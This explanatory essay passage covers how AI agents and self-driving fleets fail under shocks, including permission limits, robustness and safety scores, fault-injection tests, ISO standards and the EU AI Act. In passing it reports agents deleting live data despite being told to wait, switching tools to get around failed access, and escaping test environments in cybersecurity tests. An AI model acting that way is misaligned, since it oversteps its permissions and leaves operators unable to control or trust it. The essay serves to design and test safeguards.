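Waymo's cars waited for confirmation at dark intersections that they were designed to cross. The agents that deleted data made the opposite mistake. Replit's agent, for example, acted without permission even though its user had told it to wait.

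A stopped car does more harm the longer it waits and the more cars stop with it, so a quick answer can prevent most of the harm. A deletion may be over in seconds, before anyone can answer, but delaying the command for ten minutes usually does little harm.

Adjusting how confident a vehicle or agent must be before it acts is not enough to make it safe. An agent that is wrongly certain it is in a test environment will pass any confidence threshold. Better information about the surroundings would help, such as a map of the outage or a clear label on the production database, as would limits that still hold when the system is wrong.

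### Limits on permissions and irreversible actions

The most direct limit is to give an agent only the access its task requires. If Replit's agent had used an account without rights to the live database, the same command would have failed with an "access denied" error. The limit has to cover every credential and tool the agent can reach, because agents often switch to another tool when one fails.

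Operators can also make actions reversible. They can keep deleted records for a week before erasing them and store backups where the agent's credentials don't work. With a nightly backup of this kind, a company would lose at most about a day of data instead of three months. But restoring a database doesn't undo what happened outside it. If the wholesaler restored last night's invoice records, invoices paid this morning would appear unpaid, and the agent might pay them again.

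Limiting the number of actions software can take without approval helps when a command affects more items than expected. A pause for approval after 100 deletions would have stopped the alleged deletion of 48,000 files after about a fifth of a second.

Human approval is the most flexible limit, but it creates another shared queue. Suppose the wholesaler runs 20 agents that each ask the clerk before any unusual step. A new file type could make all 20 ask at once and keep asking, and the clerk would either fall behind or start approving requests without reading them. Approval is therefore better reserved for irreversible actions. The request should also name the affected system, because a person who sees only "Delete the database?" could make the same mistake as the agent.

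## How to judge whether a system failed safely

The same failure can be tolerable in one setting and disastrous in another, so operators need to decide what they will accept in their own setting. They need to do this before a shock arrives, because afterwards it is tempting to call whatever happened acceptable. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence.

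### A procedure for one shock

Suppose the wholesaler expects some suppliers to switch to scanned invoices. It first describes the shock and its size: 20% of incoming invoices change at once from PDFs with text to scans without it. The size matters because a system that copes at 20% may not cope at 60%, when the clerk would have three times as many scans to deal with.

Next, the wholesaler sets limits, much as Bing limits how much search relevance it can lose, and decides what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues count a system as successful when it detects that it has no sound basis for an answer and passes the case to a person. The wholesaler could apply this rule to as many invoices as the clerk can handle.

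An evaluation should measure the system before, during and after the shock. If the shock happens on a Monday, the baseline should come from similar hours on ordinary Mondays. Measurement should continue well after the shock ends, because some systems stay degraded or recover only briefly.

The wholesaler should judge the whole system and not only the model, since a later check can stop a misread total from becoming a wrong payment. A system can also fail when no part seems to have failed by itself. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it and makes the wrong repair.

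Suppose the switch comes at 10:00 one Monday. The system receives 120 invoices in the next two hours, and 24 of them are scans. It handles 102 invoices correctly, 6 time out, and 12 scans go through with wrong totals. The clerk notices at 11:30 and starts handling all scans at noon.

| Measure | Definition | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | Normal share handled correctly, minus the share during the shock | 20 points | 98% − 85% = 13 points |
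| Time to detect | From the start of the shock to the first correct alarm | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Time to recover | From the start until service is normal again and stays normal | 8 hours | 5 hours |
| Silent share | Silent failures divided by all failures | 25% | 12 of 18, or 67% |
| Spread | Other systems that the failure harmed | None | One, the cash forecast |
| Reversibility | Harmful actions that the operator could undo | All above €1,000 | 11 of 12, with €4,000 lost |

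The system stayed within its limits for the drop and the recovery, which are the easiest to see from outside, but broke the other four limits. Averaging the six results would make little sense, because a quick recovery doesn't bring back the €4,000.

Some of these measures can mislead. If 42 invoices had timed out instead of 6, the silent share would have fallen to 12 of 54, or 22%. That is within the limit, even though the system would have made just as many wrong payments and the service would have been worse. The wholesaler should report the counts as well, and it needs to check a random sample of finished payments against the original invoices to find silent failures that nobody noticed.

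### The robustness ratio

A single score is easier to compare across systems. Rabanser and colleagues calculate robustness as

robustness = min(accuracy under stress / normal accuracy, 1)

On the wholesaler's Monday, this is 85/98, or 0.87. The cap of 1 means a system gets no extra credit for doing better under stress, which is often luck.

Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio to separate reliability from ability, so a poor system can get a perfect score. A system that handles 10% of invoices correctly both before and during a shock scores 1, while one that falls from 95% to 85.5% scores 0.9, even though it is right more than eight times as often during the shock. Anyone choosing between them needs to see each system's accuracy before and during the shock as well as the ratio.

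The ratio can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose a shock lowers accuracy on 10,000 invoices from 98% to 97.9%, adding ten mistakes. The ratio is 0.999 whether all ten payments are wrong by a cent or one of them is wrong by €500,000.

A third weakness is that almost every system scores high on an easy test, as happened in Rabanser and colleagues' own tool-fault tests. They acknowledge that their tests covered only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

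### Why safety stays out of the overall score

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score is the average of three parts: robustness, consistency from run to run, and predictability, which measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. They calculate safety separately:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

A violation is a breach of a set rule, such as changing a booking without permission. Its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

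Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their averaged overall score because the worst violations are rare and would barely change it. In their example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. If safety were a fourth equal part of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower that score by only 0.0025. The researchers therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

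This is a good reason to keep safety separate, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent with one violation of the highest severity in 100 tasks, such as deleting a live database, scores 0.99, and so does an agent with four of the lowest severity. Rabanser and colleagues also report the number of violations at each severity level, which is more informative. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in their customer-service tests, so the wholesaler has reason to look at those first.

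Pan and colleagues use almost the same formula for risk and warn that severity is often very uneven, with many harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. A small test may miss the catastrophic ones, and the average severity will then be far too low.

### When to stop

During a shock, a system often has to choose between stopping and carrying on. If p is the chance of an error, E is the cost of an error and S is the cost of stopping, it should stop when

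p × E > S

If carrying on has a 2% chance of an error that causes a loss of 1,000, its expected loss is 20. If stopping causes a loss of 15, the system should stop. But if many units stop at once and get in one another's way, each stop may cause a loss of 40, and carrying on becomes the better choice. The break-even chance of error, S/E (the loss from stopping divided by the loss from an error), then rises from 1.5% to 4%.

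| Situation | Chance of error | Expected cost of carrying on | Cost of stopping | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit stops | 2% | 20 | 15 | Stop |
| Many units stop at once | 2% | 20 | 40 | Carry on |
| Many units stop at once, and errors are more likely | 5% | 50 | 40 | Stop |

Carrying on is as risky in the second row as in the first, but stopping does more harm. This is why a rule that works for a single car can fail for a whole fleet in a blackout.

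The last row matters because a shock that stops many units may also make each of them more likely to err. The system's own estimate of p would then be least reliable during the shock, when it is most needed. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rates better than earlier models' did. But a model whose confidence is accurate on ordinary tasks may still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. Unless an operator has tested the estimate under similar stress, it is safer to assume a higher p.

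A system can usually also slow down or ask a person. Suppose that asking costs 5 and reduces the chance of error to 0.2%. The total expected cost is then 5 + 2 = 7, which is lower than the cost of either stopping or carrying on. If every unit asks at once and the wait raises the cost of asking to 45, the total is 47, which is higher than both.

The rule also assumes that an operator can absorb an occasional large loss. A company that would go bankrupt after one error can't rely on averages, and most people would not accept a likely death just because it saved other drivers enough time. For harms like these, the operator should first rule out options that are too dangerous and then compare the losses from the rest.

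### Failing open or closed

The same calculation helps with the wholesaler's fraud check. Suppose the checking service goes down, the average payment is €2,000 and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. Letting a payment through unchecked then costs €2 on average. If holding a payment costs five cents an hour, the wholesaler should fail closed during a one-hour outage. If it expects the outage to last three days, holding each payment would cost €3.60, and failing open is cheaper.

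The wholesaler can handle different kinds of payments differently. If one in 20 payments to new bank accounts is fraudulent, the expected loss on each is €100, so it should hold those even during a three-day outage. It could let small payments to long-standing suppliers through and have a person approve wages.

These figures hold only while the shock remains non-adversarial. If fraudsters learn that the check is down, far more than one payment in 1,000 may be fraudulent. That risk is a strong argument for failing closed in a system that keeps intruders out.

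### How much a clean test proves

If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so 300 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%. At 1%, a service with a million requests would still have about 10,000 failures.

A useful shortcut for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials.

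| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Independence is a hard condition to meet. If the wholesaler tests 30 scans from each of ten suppliers, and each supplier's scans all pass or all fail because they share a layout, it has run ten trials rather than 300. The upper limit is then 26%. Similarly, testers can learn a lot about requests from 300 of them during one surge, but those requests count as only one trial of a surge.

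Pan and colleagues found such clustering in records of 479 occasions when test vehicles from four companies left self-driving mode. The variance in monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling, but after allowing for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

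The limit also covers only the failures that testers can detect. If their checks catch 30% of wrong payments, a 1% limit on detected wrong payments is equivalent to a limit of about 3.3% on all wrong payments.

Because agents vary from run to run, Pan and colleagues suggest also reporting how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each attempt succeeds five times in a row only 59% of the time.

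Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues want operators to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes. A wholesaler that replaces its model every two months would therefore have to repeat much of its testing six times a year.

### When a fault-injection test supports its conclusion

Even a large test can support the wrong conclusion. When an agent acts on a false reply from a tool, it may have ignored evidence that the reply was false, or it may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) introduces a benchmark to distinguish these cases.

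One study ran five agent setups with injected faults 1,191 times on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. In one kind of fault, the agent calls a tool to change a flight booking, and the tool returns a success message but leaves the booking unchanged. The agent could discover this by looking up the booking before telling the customer it was changed.

The main analysis covered 141 runs with this fault, and the agents relied on the false report in 101 of them. In 57 of those, the agent never saw the unchanged booking. In another 27, it saw the booking only after it had first used the false information. In the remaining 17, it saw the booking beforehand, so only these runs support the claim that an agent relied on a false report despite having seen evidence against it.

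The remedy depends on whether a system failed to check or ignored what it found. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the false report in all 30 of its runs, but it never looked up the booking, so these failures don't show that it would have ignored the result. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the booking in time in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that had encouraged agents to look up the booking. The agents then looked it up in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76.

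However, making the evidence available is not always enough. Another fault moved the date of a return flight to before the outbound flight. The evidence was in the same reply as the error, but the agents used the false date in all 149 runs.

He and colleagues also separate three outcomes that a tester might call recovery. Prevention means that the agent never acts on the false information, revision means that the agent later stops believing it, and repair means that someone undoes the damage. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent stopped endorsing the false report, but only after it had misinformed the customer. In the wholesaler's case, an agent that admits a total was wrong has revised its belief, but the repair is complete only when the money is returned.

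Automated analysis of the logs could not replace human reviewers. Across all 120 reviewed runs with faults, the best methods identified reliance on a fault with an F1 score of 0.82, but they found the exact step where it began in only about half of cases. An operator that measures time to detect with such a method should check a sample by hand.

The benchmark covers only four kinds of fault in two simulated businesses, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Its rule for interpreting results applies more broadly. Before concluding that an agent ignored evidence, testers should count the runs in which it had seen any.

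### What standards and law require

Carmakers have long had to decide how rare a failure must be. The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. As Lohn explains, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how hard it is to control. Together, these ratings determine a safety level from A to D, or none. A potentially fatal hazard that is difficult to control gets level D if the situation is common, but only level A if it is very rare.

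Lohn gives approximate tolerable rates of one failure in a million hours for level A and one in 100 million for level D, but warns that the standards involve much more than failure rates. Confirming the stricter rate by testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 cars driving day and night for 34 years, so developers also rely on careful design and backups. Two independent level B parts can together meet level D, but a sudden shift may break their independence, for example when the same fog affects two cameras.

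The ratings fit one car better than a fleet. A city-wide power cut gets a lower rating because it is rare, and no separate factor accounts for hundreds of cars meeting it at once. Removing the driver raises the rating because hazards become harder to control.

A second standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that work as designed in situations where the design is inadequate, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. The standard fits the San Francisco blackout better than ISO 26262 does, because a car that waits for confirmation at a dark signal may not be malfunctioning.

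The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, applies to all kinds of AI systems. It calls for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond the limits of its knowledge, but each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. Pan and colleagues summarise the framework's four functions as governing (assigning responsibility), mapping the context, measuring the risks, and managing them.

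| | Covers | Who sets the tolerable level | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics | The standard, through its safety levels | Binding if a regulator or contract requires it |
| ISO 21448 | Vehicles whose design can't handle a situation | The developer, who must justify it | Binding if a regulator or contract requires it |
| NIST framework | AI systems in general | Each organisation | Voluntary |
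| Article 15, EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Mainly the provider, until detailed standards exist | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resilient to errors and faults and to state their accuracy in the instructions for use, according to the text published by the European Commission. But the article sets no minimum accuracy under stress and no maximum recovery time. It covers attacks in a separate paragraph.

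These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the listed areas include employment, education and credit assessment, and that the postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for those areas.

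Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so an operator could lose the exemption by making major changes to an older system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

How resilient a system must be is still unclear. Providers that follow the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard as published, on quality management. The others are still in development.

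The Act's high-risk rules could apply to a hospital's sepsis alarm from 2028 if it counts as a medical device. Cars come mainly under separate EU vehicle rules. The wholesaler's invoice system is probably not high-risk under the Act, and for many ordinary business systems like it, the only limits on acceptable failure may be the ones the operator sets.

### Shocks that nobody imagined

The main objection to this testing is that it covers only the shocks someone thought of. Safety cases have a similar limit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe under stated conditions, and Hodge and colleagues point out that nobody can assume its guarantees hold outside those conditions.

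One reply is to set limits that hold whatever the cause. If the wholesaler's bank refuses to pay out more than €50,000 a day, the system can't overpay by more than that in a day, whether the error comes from a scan, a currency converter or something nobody has considered. Pan and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits in separate software that an agent can't change or switch off. They would specify an agent's duties in as much detail as a junior operator's, but give it no more authority than an untrusted account.

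To set such a limit, the wholesaler needs to foresee the harm but not its cause, which is usually easier. But a cap on payments doesn't stop an agent from sending confidential prices to a competitor. It can also block legitimate payments on a busy day, and the software that enforces it needs testing too, because it may have faults.

Engineers can also choose tests at random, varying the type, size, duration and timing of faults instead of testing one expected fault at a time. This can expose combinations that nobody would have picked, such as a slow tool during a surge of scanned invoices. If 1% of the possible combinations are dangerous, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting at least one. If only 0.01% are dangerous, the chance is 3%. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating tests where failures seem most likely or most severe. Random tests still draw from a list that people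 wrote, so they will never include a fault that is missing from it.

Live drills depend less on such a list. An operator switches off part of the real system while staff stand ready to restore it. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's servers. The operator still chooses what to switch off, but the effects can spread through the real system's connections, including ones nobody had documented. A drill before November 2025 might have shown Cloudflare that its dashboard's login page depended on another of its products.

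Drills can cause the harm they are meant to prevent. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity tests in which agents escaped poorly isolated test environments and affected real systems. A drill should therefore start small, avoid irreversible actions and be quick to stop. The wholesaler could disconnect its currency converter for ten minutes on a quiet morning, with outgoing payments on hold, and see whether the agent reports the problem or queues a payment at an invented rate.
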